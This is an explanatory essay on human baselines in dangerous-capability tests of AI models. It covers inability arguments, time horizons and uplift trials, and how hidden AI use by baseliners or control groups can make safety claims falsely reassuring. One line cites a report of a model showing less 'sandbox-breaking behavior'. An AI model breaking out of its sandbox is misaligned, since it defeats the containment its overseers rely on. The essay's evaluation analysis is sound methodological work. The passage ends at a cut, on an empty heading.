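# Human baselines in dangerous-capability tests when the humans use AI

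## What is a human baseline, and what does it do in an argument that a model is not dangerous?

Developers of large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities before release, and so do government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent evaluators such as METR. They mainly test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it could take over AI research itself. A score on these tests is hard to interpret on its own. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests, that a score of 60 per cent on a set of biology questions does not by itself show what risk a model poses. Evaluators therefore often recruit people, called baseliners, to attempt the same tasks. A human baseline is the measured performance of these people, used as a reference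 point for the model's score.

Human baselines are mainly used in inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, whatever safeguards surround it. *Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates this with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant who cannot walk, which is inability. It is also safe if the robber is in jail, if he does not steal, or if a trustworthy security chief vouches for its safety, and each of these has a counterpart in arguments about AI. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses an inability argument because it is the simplest kind, and notes that developers at the time largely relied on inability, explicitly or implicitly.

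### From a threat to a conclusion

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a terrorist complete a weapons project, so evaluators name an outcome they cannot accept, list the ways a person or a model might bring it about, and design proxy tasks, which are safe to test and each stand in for part of the real threat. The argument is that a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real thing. In the template by Goemans and colleagues, the threat is a technical non-expert who uses a model to attack critical infrastructure with the skill of a cybersecurity apprentice. The proxy tasks are puzzles in which the solver has to find a string hidden in a target system. The argument rests on a claim that evaluators can check, for instance that the model did not score higher than the apprentice baseline on the puzzles. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the same structure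 with a list of capability red lines and evidence that the model crosses none of them.

In an invented example, a developer worries that its model could let an untrained person do a certain kind of specialist troubleshooting. Its evaluators write 100 harmless tasks that call for the same reasoning. They recruit 30 novices, who are science graduates without training in the specialism, and 20 experts with doctorates in it. Everyone gets a day and a web browser and promises not to use AI. The novices solve 30 tasks on average and the experts 65. Before anyone runs the model, the developer writes down that it will treat the capability as absent if the model scores below 30, test further if it scores from 30 to 65, and treat the capability as present if it scores above 65. The model solves 24. The developer concludes that the model does worse than untrained people with a search engine and cannot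 give them expertise they lack.

McCaslin and colleagues give a model paragraph for safety reports that follows much the same logic. In it, an imaginary developer commits in advance to ruling out expert-level laboratory troubleshooting if a model scores below 60 per cent on a multiple-choice test, the average for science undergraduates. The cut-off is designed only to rule the skill out, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work. A model that scores below it almost certainly lacks the skill, but one that passes has shown rather little and needs more testing.

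The example model scored below the novices' average, but the gap could be due to chance. If the 100 tasks count as a sample from a larger pool, a single run with 24 successes has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 32, which includes the bar of 30. The bar is uncertain too. If the novices' individual scores have a standard deviation of 12, the interval for their average is about 25 to 35 with 30 novices and about 21 to 39 with ten. This is one reason *Safety Cases* recommends a margin of safety, meaning evidence that the model is far from the dangerous level, such as its failure on easier versions of the tasks. The example model has a small margin against the novices and a large one against the experts, and which of the two matters depends on the threat.

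An inability argument has other premises that no baseline can support. The evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability, by fine-tuning it on the tasks if necessary. The model must stay incapable as users build new tools around it. The people who listed the routes to disaster must be about as inventive as a real attacker. Goemans and colleagues add that a developer in a hurry to release a model has an incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly.

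### Three uses for the people's results

In the example so far, the people's results set a bar that the model has to stay below, so the argument depends heavily on who those people are. A baseline's reference population is the group of people it represents, together with the tools they have. Researchers who want to know how close AI is to general human ability may choose a broad population. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), for example, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the model. A misuse evaluator wants a much narrower group, the would-be attackers. Attackers don't volunteer for studies, so students and professionals take their place, but they have different motives and may be less patient.

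People's results can also measure how hard a task is, in which case they supply the units and leave the verdict to something else. A task that 5 per cent of novices solve is harder than one that 80 per cent solve. Time works as well. Say that successful experts need under fifteen minutes for 40 of the 100 tasks, between fifteen minutes and two hours for 35, and longer for the other 25. The model's 24 successes turn out to be 20 from the short tasks, 4 from the middle group and none from the long ones. Evaluators can fit a curve to such data, for example

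P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a skilled person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. In general, a time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Here it comes to some minutes, and a developer could argue that a threat which takes experts weeks is far out of reach.

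The last use is in a trial, where the evaluators recruit 60 new novices and randomly assign half to web search alone and half to web search plus the model. The control group, the people in a trial who work without the AI system under test, solves 30 tasks on average, and the other group solves 37. The difference of 7 is the uplift, the change in people's performance that access to an AI system causes, compared with a stated alternative. With the same spread of scores as before, the 95 per cent interval for the uplift runs from about 1 to 13.

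The model scored below the novices on its own, yet it improved their scores. A model that solves only 24 tasks may still solve some that its user cannot, and may offer useful hints on others. Whether the inability argument holds depends on what the developer meant by "cannot uplift". For Goemans and colleagues, it means that the model cannot raise a non-expert to the level of the next kind of attacker. The assisted novices scored 37, far below the experts' 65, so the claim holds in that sense, though not if any gain counts as uplift. The field uses the word in conflicting ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND, a US research organisation, uses it for any gain in human performance, the UK AI Security Institute uses it for help to bad actors, and OpenAI, on the rare occasions when it used the word, meant a difference between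 versions of a model.

### Baselines, control groups and leaks

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes baseliners from control groups. The number 30 came up above once for each. The paper, revised in May 2026, draws on interviews from July and August 2025 with 16 practitioners who had run uplift trials or were running one. The team, led from RAND, approached 53 people, whom it found through published trials and then through recommendations. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials. Six dealt mainly with biology, and seven considered worst-case misuse. Half of the samples had 110 participants or fewer, and the largest had nearly 5,000. Three of the studies will probably never be published, for reasons of security or commercial secrecy, which is much of the reason for doing interviews. Only one interviewee worked at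 an AI company, and 14 of the 16 were at US institutions. The study is good evidence of the problems trial designers face and how they handle them, but it does not measure how often things go wrong, and the interviewees were speaking about the AI tools of mid-2025.

In their usage, a control condition is the comparison group inside one study, which isolates the effect of the AI system. A baseline is a reference point for setting results in context, across studies or over time. A control group comes from the same pool as the assisted group and does the same tasks in the same weeks. If novices in general have become better at searching the web, both groups benefit and the comparison still holds. A baseline may date from two years before the model existed, so it can miss such changes. But the control group cannot show whether 37 tasks is a dangerous level of performance. Judging that requires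 a baseline, in this case the experts' 65.

Contamination occurs when baseliners or members of a control group use forbidden AI tools. Paskov and colleagues distinguish it from spillover, in which exposure to AI spreads indirectly, through other people. A control participant who opens a chatbot on her phone contaminates the trial. If she learns a method the model suggested while having lunch with someone from the assisted group, that is spillover, though she has broken no rule about AI use. One interviewee expected cheating to matter far more in these trials than in medicine, because patients in a drug trial's control group can rarely get the drug. The paper says that other fields know the problems of choosing a control condition and preventing leaks between groups well, but that their usual remedies are inadequate when the treatment is a language model. Longer and more realistic studies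 are more exposed to both contamination and spillover than short, supervised ones.

### What can happen to the novices' 30

The figure of 30 can be misleading for three separate reasons, which are easy to confuse because they all come from people having AI tools.

One is hidden AI use, where some novices use a chatbot after promising not to and the developer does not know which ones did. Depending on how the developer uses the baseline, this may raise the score the model is compared against, shrink the measured uplift, or make tasks seem to take unaided people less time than they do.

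Another is a change in the reference population. The novices may have kept their promise, and the 30 may be a true unaided baseline, meaning one from people who used no generative AI. But if science graduates now use AI every day, a graduate without it is no longer typical of the group, and recruits may decline to take part if they can't use it. The alternative is an AI-assisted baseline, from people who use the AI tools normally available to them at the time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds refer to raising human abilities or automating expert work without specifying which baseline applies. The template of Goemans and colleagues explicitly calls for the unaided performance of different attackers, and gives people who rely solely on internet search as an example. The sample text of McCaslin and colleagues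 also specifies an unaided baseline, with hypothetical experts who can use the whole internet except AI assistants.

A baseline can also go out of date. The 30 may have been right in the year the novices sat the test and wrong now. One of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that even a repeat with the same people six months later would be hard to compare, because they would have grown more used to language models. The same interviewee warned that continually updating the baseline creates a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model looks like a small step beyond the baseline while absolute capability rises a long way. A developer can avoid that drift by using a fixed-date baseline, which compares the model with the tools available in a named past year, such as 2021. Or it can accept the drift and assess only marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what is possible with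 tools already available, including other AI models.

### Where developers still argue from inability

Inability arguments no longer hold in some cases at the lower thresholds. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help to people seeking biological weapons (*System card*, 2025), and it released the model under the stricter safeguards that it calls ASL-3. Failing to rule out a capability is weaker than showing that it exists, but either way the case for release has to rely on the safeguards.

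Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, contains both kinds of argument. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern the synthesis of known chemical and biological weapons, and deploys it with expanded biological safeguards. It does not treat the model as having CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel weapons, because the model's failures limit how far it can stand in for scarce human expertise. This is an inability argument that compares the model with experts rather than novices. According to MCNAIR, which reviewed the same finding for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, the threshold concerns a well-resourced team replacing extremely specialised experts, and the evidence depends heavily on evaluations that need many hours of human work. In cybersecurity, Anthropic also combines a narrow inability claim, that it sees no sign of Opus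 5.5 developing novel offensive capabilities, with safeguards against misuse of the capabilities the model does have.

Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the version open to the general public, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and high-risk cyber tasks. Anthropic again judged the CB-2 threshold not met. Some of its evidence, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, compares the model with humans far less directly than the simple case of 100 tasks does. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. None of these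 figures comes from people who did the work without the model. "Without Claude Mythos 5.2" could also mean with no AI or with a rival's model, which might give very different numbers of days. The estimate nearly doubled in seven weeks, but the finding stayed the same because Anthropic based it on the model's poor scientific judgement and low marks for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the finding but asks what higher number would have changed it, which the developer in the invented example had written down beforehand.

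Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's finding on AI research. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic had argued that the model was far from replacing its research staff and that its measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. For Mythos 5.2, it again concluded that the threshold was not met. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3, although the estimate concerned a different internal model. Both figures depend on an estimate of how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI.

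## Which way does hidden AI use push the conclusion?

To measure what people can do without AI, an evaluator has to recruit participants and ask them not to use it. Some may use it anyway. The effect on the result depends on how many do, how much the AI helps them, and how the evaluator uses the numbers. The figures below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic, except those attributed to a named study.

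### Pass rates

Say that unaided novices pass 20 per cent of a set of tasks and novices with a chatbot pass 60 per cent. If a share c of the baseliners secretly use the chatbot, the evaluator sees

observed = (1 − c) × unaided + c × aided.

Suppose novices pass 20 per cent of the tasks alone and 60 per cent with AI. If a share c of 25 per cent secretly use AI, the measured baseline is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 60 = 30 per cent. A model that passes 25 per cent of the tasks then looks worse than novices, although it is better than novices who work alone. The error is c × (aided − unaided), here 10 points, so it grows as chatbots improve even if the number of people who cheat stays the same.

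A threefold gap between aided and unaided novices is plausible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares past studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. In one, AI multiplied the accuracy of 57 novices on biology tasks by 4.16. In another, the ratios were 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. Several others found no clear gain, including a trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants and a laboratory study with eight. Hidden AI use doesn't distort the baseline if the AI doesn't help anyone.

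Hidden use also spreads the scores out. Suppose 30 novices would average 20 points without AI, with a standard deviation of 12. If hidden AI use raises a quarter of them to around 60, the standard deviation rises to about 21, and the 95 per cent interval for the group's average runs from about 22 to 38. This interval is much wider but still excludes the true unaided average of 20, so reporting it doesn't protect the evaluator from the error.

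The formula is exact only if the novices who cheat are otherwise like those who don't. If the weaker novices cheat, the quarter who use AI might have had a pass rate of 8 per cent without it, while the rest have a pass rate of 24 per cent. The true average is still 20 per cent, but the observed baseline is 33 per cent. Excluding the cheaters lowers it to 24 per cent, but a model that scores 22 per cent still looks worse than unaided novices when it is slightly better. If the strongest novices cheat instead, with a pass rate of 32 per cent without AI against 16 per cent for the rest, excluding them leaves a baseline of 16 per cent. A model that scores 18 per cent then looks better than unaided novices when it is worse, which is a false alarm.

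### Working times and time horizons

Hidden AI use makes tasks look shorter when people's results are used to measure difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed skilled professionals on software tasks and took each task's length to be the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. They left out failures and attempts with problems such as the use of disallowed AI tools, but any forbidden AI use they missed would make a task look shorter.

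A geometric mean averages logarithms, so if a task takes T hours unaided, AI multiplies working time by r, and a share c of the successful attempts used it, the geometric mean is T × r^c. For example, if AI halves the time on a four-hour task and 30 per cent of the successful attempts used it, the geometric mean is 4 × 0.5^0.3, or 3.25 hours.

The curve that evaluators fit to find the horizon h depends on task length t only through the ratio t/h. If hidden AI use shortens every measured task length by the same factor, the fitted h shrinks by that factor too. If a true horizon of four hours is measured as 3.25, the difference is 0.3 of a doubling. At the rate of one doubling every 207 days that Kwa and colleagues estimated, the model appears about two months less advanced than it is. The slope of the trend doesn't change, because every model's horizon shrinks by the same factor, but a model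 that has passed a safety threshold set at a fixed number of hours can be measured as below it.

The size of the error depends on the share of successful attempts that used AI, which can be much larger than the share of people who cheat. If 30 per cent of baseliners use AI and pass 60 per cent of the time, while the others pass 20 per cent of the time, then 56 per cent of the successes come from people with AI. The four-hour task would then be measured as taking 2.7 hours. The problem should be worst on long tasks, where Kwa and colleagues often saw fewer than half of the baseliners succeed.

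A time estimate is more sensitive to hidden AI use if it accounts for failed attempts, because hidden use both lowers the working time and raises the pass rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats a task as longer when fewer people succeed at it. The crudest way to do this is to divide working time by the pass rate. Without AI, the task has a working time of 4 hours and a pass rate of 20 per cent, which gives an estimate of 20 hours. If 30 per cent of baseliners use AI, the working time falls to 2.7 hours and the pass rate rises to 32 per cent, which gives about 8.5 hours.

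People's scores can also set the mark that a model must reach for its attempt to count as a success. Kwa and colleagues used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the mark for a handful of eight-hour machine learning problems from a test called RE-Bench. Those people had access to AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their scores "may be biased upwards" as a result. If so, the mark is higher than unaided people would have set and the model gets fewer successes. Contamination has a similar effect, although here nobody broke a rule.

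An understatement of 19 per cent is not large for this kind of measurement. In a list of cautions about the time horizon, METR puts the error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and says that using an arithmetic instead of a geometric mean would raise average task times by about 25 per cent. A later METR analysis suggests that 80 per cent of single attempts fall within about three times the task's true length. But the error from hidden AI use, unlike this last one, does not shrink as more people attempt each task.

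Other errors push published horizons up. Noise in the task lengths probably inflates the horizons of the most capable models, by an amount that METR could not determine. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its task lengths probably exceed what an expert would need on the job, because the contractors start each task without context. In a small test by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. So a published horizon may not be too low, even though hidden AI use pushes it down.

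### Uplift trials

In a trial, hidden AI use by the controls makes their results resemble those of the group given the model. If the assisted group passes 35 per cent of the tasks and unaided controls would pass 20 per cent, the true uplift is 15 points. But if 20 per cent of the controls use an equally good AI and get the full benefit, the control group passes 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 35 = 23 per cent, and the measured uplift falls to 12 points.

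The sample needed for a given chance of detecting an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the trial now needs (15/12)², or 1.56, times as many people. If the planned sample gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting the true effect, that chance falls to about 61 per cent, which roughly doubles the risk of wrongly reporting no significant uplift. The 1.56 is an underestimate, because scores vary more in a group where some people cheat. With the standard deviation of 12 used earlier, the trial needs nearer 1.76 times as many people.

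Recruiting the extra people restores the chance of finding some effect, but the estimate stays at 12 points. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials*, a paper on medical trials, warns that a larger sample alone cannot deal with contamination, and that contamination may exaggerate an effect as well as weaken it when it is uneven between the groups. If a developer has said that an uplift of 14 points would count as dangerous, a bigger contaminated trial will only make the developer more confident that the uplift is below that threshold.

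Hidden AI use also shrinks ratios, and it shrinks large ones most. If a share c of the controls get the AI's full benefit, a true ratio R is measured as R / (1 + c × (R − 1)). In a trial where the AI multiplied novices' performance by 4.16, a fifth of the controls getting the full benefit would lower the reported ratio to about 2.5. That would fall below the threshold of a developer that had set its alarm at a threefold improvement.

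*A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* reports a rate below a fifth in trials of complex mental-health treatments, where typically about one in eight controls received the treatment meant for the other group. At that rate, the 15 points would be measured as 13, and the trial would need about 31 per cent more people. But this contamination came mostly through clinicians who treated both groups and through talk among clinicians or participants, so the rate may not carry over to chatbot trials. Estimating how many baseliners and controls really use AI requires direct evidence.

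Measured uplift can shrink even if nobody cheats. McCaslin and colleagues note that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that AI now produces some of the content they find. If this gives every control an extra two points, measured uplift falls from 15 points to 13. Some people in the assisted group may also ignore the model. If a tenth of them do, and a fifth of the controls cheat, the difference in AI use between the groups is 90 − 20 = 70 percentage points, and measured uplift falls from 15 points to 10.5.

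Researchers can correct for hidden AI use if they know who used what. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends comparing the groups as assigned (intention-to-treat analysis), then checking the result with an estimate of the effect on the people who complied. In the simplest case, the check divides the observed uplift by the difference in AI use between the groups, which gives 12 / 0.8 = 15. This works only if 20 per cent of the controls did use AI and it helped them as much as the tested model would have. For an inability argument, the estimate for compliers should probably be the main analysis and intention-to-treat the check, because intention-to-treat errs in the developer's favour.

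### Why the errors tend to reassure

Trialists usually consider contamination one of the less harmful errors because it makes a treatment's effect harder to show, so an effect that still appears is more convincing. But a developer making an inability argument hopes to show that the model does not beat people, or does not help them, and contamination makes that result easier to get.

The same problem arises in medicine in non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a stated margin. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* gives an extreme case: if every patient in a trial of two drugs stops taking them soon after enrolling, neither drug can come out better, and each will probably be declared non-inferior to the other. Similarly, if all the controls in an AI trial used the tested model at home, the trial would show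 no uplift, however dangerous the model.

Even a small amount of hidden AI use matters. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) reports that if 10 per cent of participants cross over to the other group, the chance of wrongly declaring a worse treatment non-inferior can rise from the intended 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent. These figures come from simulations with particular margins and outcomes, so they should not be applied directly to AI trials. But the direction of the error is the same in any trial that claims uplift stays below some limit.

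Agreement between two methods of analysis doesn't settle much. Mo and colleagues discuss a trial that compared reducing an arthritis drug with continuing the full dose. Of the 121 patients in the reduction group, 45 stayed on the full dose because their disease was poorly controlled, and 9 of the 59 in the other group reduced theirs. Reduction appeared no worse, both in a comparison of the assigned groups and in one limited to patients who had followed their assignment. But the doses taken in the assigned groups had become too similar, and the patients who managed on less may have been the mildly ill ones, so both analyses may have been biased toward finding no difference. A safety report that gives its result with and without the participants suspected of using AI could have the same weakness.

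### When the direction changes

Hidden AI use gives false reassurance only if AI helps the people who use it, and it doesn't always. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "uplift" a misnomer in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, the March version of their interview study, because some uplift studies find no gain. METR has measured a slowdown among experienced software developers. If AI makes people 20 per cent slower and 30 per cent of attempts used it, the four-hour task would be measured at 4 × 1.2^0.3, or 4.2 hours. The model's horizon would then come out slightly too long, and the developer would worry a little too much.

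A baseliner who works more slowly with an AI may still pass more often. Hidden AI use could then raise the pass-rate baseline, which makes a model look weaker, and lengthen the task times, which makes it look stronger, in the same safety report.

Hidden AI use can make a task look longer even when it speeds everybody up, because it changes who finishes. For example, four baseliners might each complete a task unaided in four hours, while two others who would have given up secretly use AI and finish in seven. The geometric mean of the successful times rises from 4 hours to 4.8, because the two slower times are now included. Whether this outweighs the usual shortening of times depends on how many failures AI turns into successes and how late those people finish.

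In trials, controls who lose interest can cause a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that access to AI may raise people's motivation, so that part of a measured gain reflects extra effort. Controls who are disappointed at not getting AI may also try less hard than unaided people normally would. This matches the one clear exception that Mo and colleagues found among simple patterns of non-adherence, in which patients assigned the weaker treatment end up with something weaker still and the gap between the groups widens. A control group can include both people who use AI against the rules and people who have stopped trying, and the group's average doesn't show which had more influence.

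### Comparing task by task

The pass-rate example has another weakness, which concerns what the baseliners' AI can do. Suppose there are ten tasks, the tested model solves five, and unaided novices pass each task 30 per cent of the time. A quarter of the baseliners secretly use a chatbot that is no better than the tested model and helps only with tasks it can solve itself, so it helps with at most the five tasks the tested model solves. If it raises its users' pass rate to 80 per cent on all five, the evaluator sees a pass rate of 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 80 = 42.5 per cent on those tasks and 30 per cent on the others.

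The overall baseline is now 36.25 instead of 30, so the average is wrong. But the baseline on the five tasks that the model fails is right. If the developer argues that the model fails at things which three in ten untrained people manage, the argument is as good, or as bad, as it was before anyone cheated. (It may not be very good. Models are uneven, and almost any model will fail some tasks that people find manageable.)

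If the baseliners use a chatbot stronger than the tested model, one that also solves three of the five tasks the model fails, the measured baseline on those three also rises to 42.5%. The evaluator then concludes that the model fails tasks that more than four in ten novices can do, when only three in ten can do them without AI, and gives these failures too much weight.

In the first example, the model scores 25 per cent and the baseline is 30 per cent. If the hidden chatbot solves no more tasks than the tested model and helps people only with tasks it can do alone, it can help with at most a quarter of the tasks. Even if aided novices never fail those, they pass 25 + 0.2 × 75 = 40 per cent overall, well below the 60 per cent in the example. The observed baseline is then at most 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 25 per cent, no higher than the model's score. For the baseline to exceed the model's score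 in that example, the baseliners need a better AI than the one under test, or an AI that helps people with tasks it cannot do alone.

How much hidden use matters depends on which model is under test. A developer testing the most capable model anywhere, before release, can expect the baseliners' AI to be weaker than its own. A developer whose model trails its rivals has more reason to worry, as does anyone testing a small or older model, because their baseliners can easily use a better one. The same applies to trials. If the cheating controls use a weaker model that gives them half the benefit, the 15-point uplift would be measured as 13.5 instead of 12. If they use a stronger one that gives them twice the benefit, it would be measured as 9.

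The argument requires that a weaker AI solves roughly a subset of the tasks a stronger one solves. There is some evidence for this. Kwa and colleagues ran models from 2019 to 2025 on the same software tasks and found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. Success also seems to depend largely on the task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. But with a correlation of 0.73, a weaker model could still solve some tasks that a stronger one fails, and the figure may not hold for biology.

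The other requirement, that an AI helps only with tasks it can solve, is less likely to hold. A person can use a partial answer, a good search term or a pointer to the right method. If the chatbot in the ten-task example lifts aided novices from 30 to 40 per cent on the tasks it cannot solve, the evaluator measures 32.5 per cent on those tasks instead of 30, a small error where before there was none. A confident wrong answer could also pull people below 30 per cent, which would make the model's failures look less serious than they are.

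By the same reasoning, time horizons are partly protected. Suppose a model solves every task that takes humans up to four hours and fails every task that takes six hours or more. The evaluator places the horizon midway on a logarithmic scale, at 4.9 hours. If hidden AI use shortens human times only on the tasks the model solves, the measured time for the four-hour task falls to 3.25 hours and the six-hour task is unchanged. The horizon then falls to 4.4 hours, a drop of 10 per cent, compared with 19 per cent if AI use had shortened every task by the same proportion.

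Readers can judge how much hidden AI use affects the conclusion if the evaluator keeps human results for each task and reports them separately for the tasks the model solved and the tasks it failed, but they can't judge this from a single average.

| Use of the people's results | Condition | Direction of error | Effect on the safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate as a bar for the model | AI helps the baseliners who use it | Bar too high, model looks weaker | False reassurance |
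| Average pass rate as a bar, suspected cheats removed | Cheats were the weaker baseliners | Bar too high | False reassurance |
| Average pass rate as a bar, suspected cheats removed | Cheats were the stronger baseliners | Bar too low | False alarm |
| Pass rates on the tasks the model fails | Baseliners' AI no better than the tested model | Little or none, unless the AI gives useful hints | Claim roughly unchanged |
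| Pass rates on the tasks the model fails | Baseliners' AI better than the tested model | Failed tasks look too easy | False reassurance |
| People's average score as the mark for success | AI raises people's scores | Model gets too few successes | False reassurance |
| Working times, used for a time horizon | AI speeds people up | Tasks look too short, horizon too short | False reassurance |
| Working times, used for a time horizon | AI slows people down, or lets slow people finish | Tasks look too long, horizon too long | False alarm |
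| Control group in an uplift trial | Controls use AI that helps them | Uplift too small, and harder to detect | False reassurance |
| Control group in an uplift trial | Controls lose motivation | Uplift too large | False alarm |

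## What do the rules on AI use forbid, and what do they leave open?

The arithmetic above divides people into those who used AI and those who did not. Before a study starts, researchers have to tell their baseliners and control groups what counts as using AI, and different researchers have defined it quite differently.

### METR's list of tools

METR's rule, the most detailed of those discussed here, applied to baseliners on HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. HCAST supplies many of the task lengths used to calculate the time horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated those lengths from the 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460. They don't list the AI tools they disallowed.

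A reader of METR's work later quoted the instructions in an online discussion. According to that quotation, baseliners could use any software compatible with METR's set-up except Copilot (which writes code as the user types), other AI tools, Wolfram Alpha (a calculation service), and online services that require an account. The quoted text includes the line "Google does not count as an AI tool, ChatGPT does". Baseliners could always search the web, even if a task's own instructions ruled out internet use. They could add code-editor extensions such as linters, which flag likely errors, but not tools that would solve the task for them.

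A baseliner could judge a tool by whether it is AI, whether it needs an account, or whether it does the work, and these tests can give different answers. Wolfram Alpha is forbidden even though it is not a chatbot. An online notebook in which a programmer has kept notes for years also seems to be forbidden, because it needs an account. Losing it would probably make the programmer slower than at work, which lengthens the measured task time and so the model's time horizon. Hidden AI use usually causes the opposite error. Web access also shortens the measured time and the horizon if the person had it but the model had to do the task offline.

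On its page of current measurements, METR says only that baseliners "generally" get the same instructions and affordances as the AI agents. This leaves unclear whether people could use AI, since the agent is itself an AI. The people whose scores set the standard for the RE-Bench problems did have AI tools, so the human results behind a single time horizon were collected under at least two different rules.

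### Amazon's search engine

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports an Amazon study of whether a model helps people with little scientific training write plans for an attack. Some participants had the model from the start. Others worked without it for a day and then stopped. A crossover group worked without it on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Participants without the model had "internet access via a traditional search engine".

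Amazon compared plans written from scratch with the model against all the plans written without it on the first day. It also compared the crossover group's second-day plans with their first-day plans. Nobody spent a second day revising without the model, so any gain from having more time counts as uplift in the second comparison, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. The crossover group's first-day plans appear in both comparisons, so if those people secretly used a chatbot on the first day, both estimates of uplift would tend to shrink.

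Amazon defines material uplift as the gain over other publicly available research or tools, such as standard internet search, open literature and community forums. A rival company's free chatbot is also a publicly available tool, but Amazon's control group had only a traditional search engine. If the control group had been able to use such a chatbot, the measured uplift would probably have been smaller.

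Amazon confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. The lack of confirmed uplift in the other three domains is less reassuring if the "traditional" search engine displayed AI answers above its links.

An earlier RAND trial, which the same paper describes, assigned 15 teams to either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. At that time, "internet only" described working without AI fairly accurately, but researchers using the phrase now would have to explain it.

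### Anthropic's year

Anthropic restricted its control group by date rather than by tool, allowing "2023 level online resources", according to McCaslin and colleagues, who understand this as a way to keep AI from influencing the group.

Read literally, the phrase doesn't exclude AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the models that RAND gave its assisted teams were available in the summer of 2023. A control group allowed to use everything that was online in 2023 could therefore use tools that RAND treated as the intervention. Anthropic presumably meant the web as it was before AI spread through it, but it can only give participants today's web with restrictions. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues wrote that parts of the internet already looked fairly different from 2023, and suggested that researchers might have to keep control groups off certain search engines or websites.

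They also mention Anthropic's controlled trial of AI help with acquiring and planning biological weapons, from its report on the Claude 4 models. They consider such tests valuable, but less so if outsiders can't examine the methods. A control condition is hard to examine if it is described only by a year and the word "level".

| Study or text | Permitted tools | Forbidden tools | What the wording leaves undefined |
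|---|---|---|---|
| METR's baseliners on HCAST tasks | Usual software, Google, web search, editor extensions that don't solve the task | ChatGPT, Copilot, other AI tools, Wolfram Alpha, services that require an account | AI answers on Google's results page, AI-written web pages, editors with AI built in |
| Amazon's study | A traditional search engine | The tested model, and other chatbots by implication | Whether "traditional" excludes AI answers |
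| RAND's trial | The internet | Language models | AI-written web pages |
| Anthropic's control condition | "2023 level online resources" | Later resources, and AI by intention | Which part of 2023, chatbots already public then, how to restrict today's web |
| Sample text in the STREAM standard | The whole internet and basic computational tools, including molecular modelling software | AI assistance tools | AI inside search engines or modelling software, use of AI during breaks |

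### AI that people don't ask for

METR's rules forbid baseliners from using chatbots but don't count Google as an AI tool. Google now puts AI-written summaries above many of its search results, so a baseliner can read one without breaking the rules, even though it may be the same paragraph that ChatGPT would have written.

AI in search differs from cheating because it can reach everyone in the control group, and the usual correction then fails. In the earlier trial example, where the true uplift is 15 points, suppose search summaries raise every control participant from 20 to 23 per cent. The measured uplift falls to 12 points. The correction divides this by the difference between the two groups in the share of people who used AI. If researchers don't count reading a summary as AI use, they divide 12 by 1 and keep the wrong figure. If they do count it, everyone in both groups used AI, so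 the difference is zero and they can't divide by it. To get the right answer, they would need to know that the summaries deliver a fifth of the model's benefit, and finding that out would take another control group without summaries.

AI-written web pages are even harder to exclude. METR's baseliners could consult sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, but a baseliner can't reliably tell whether someone pasted an answer from a chatbot. Researchers could limit participants to older pages, but that would also exclude everything people have written since.

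### Tools that were once called AI

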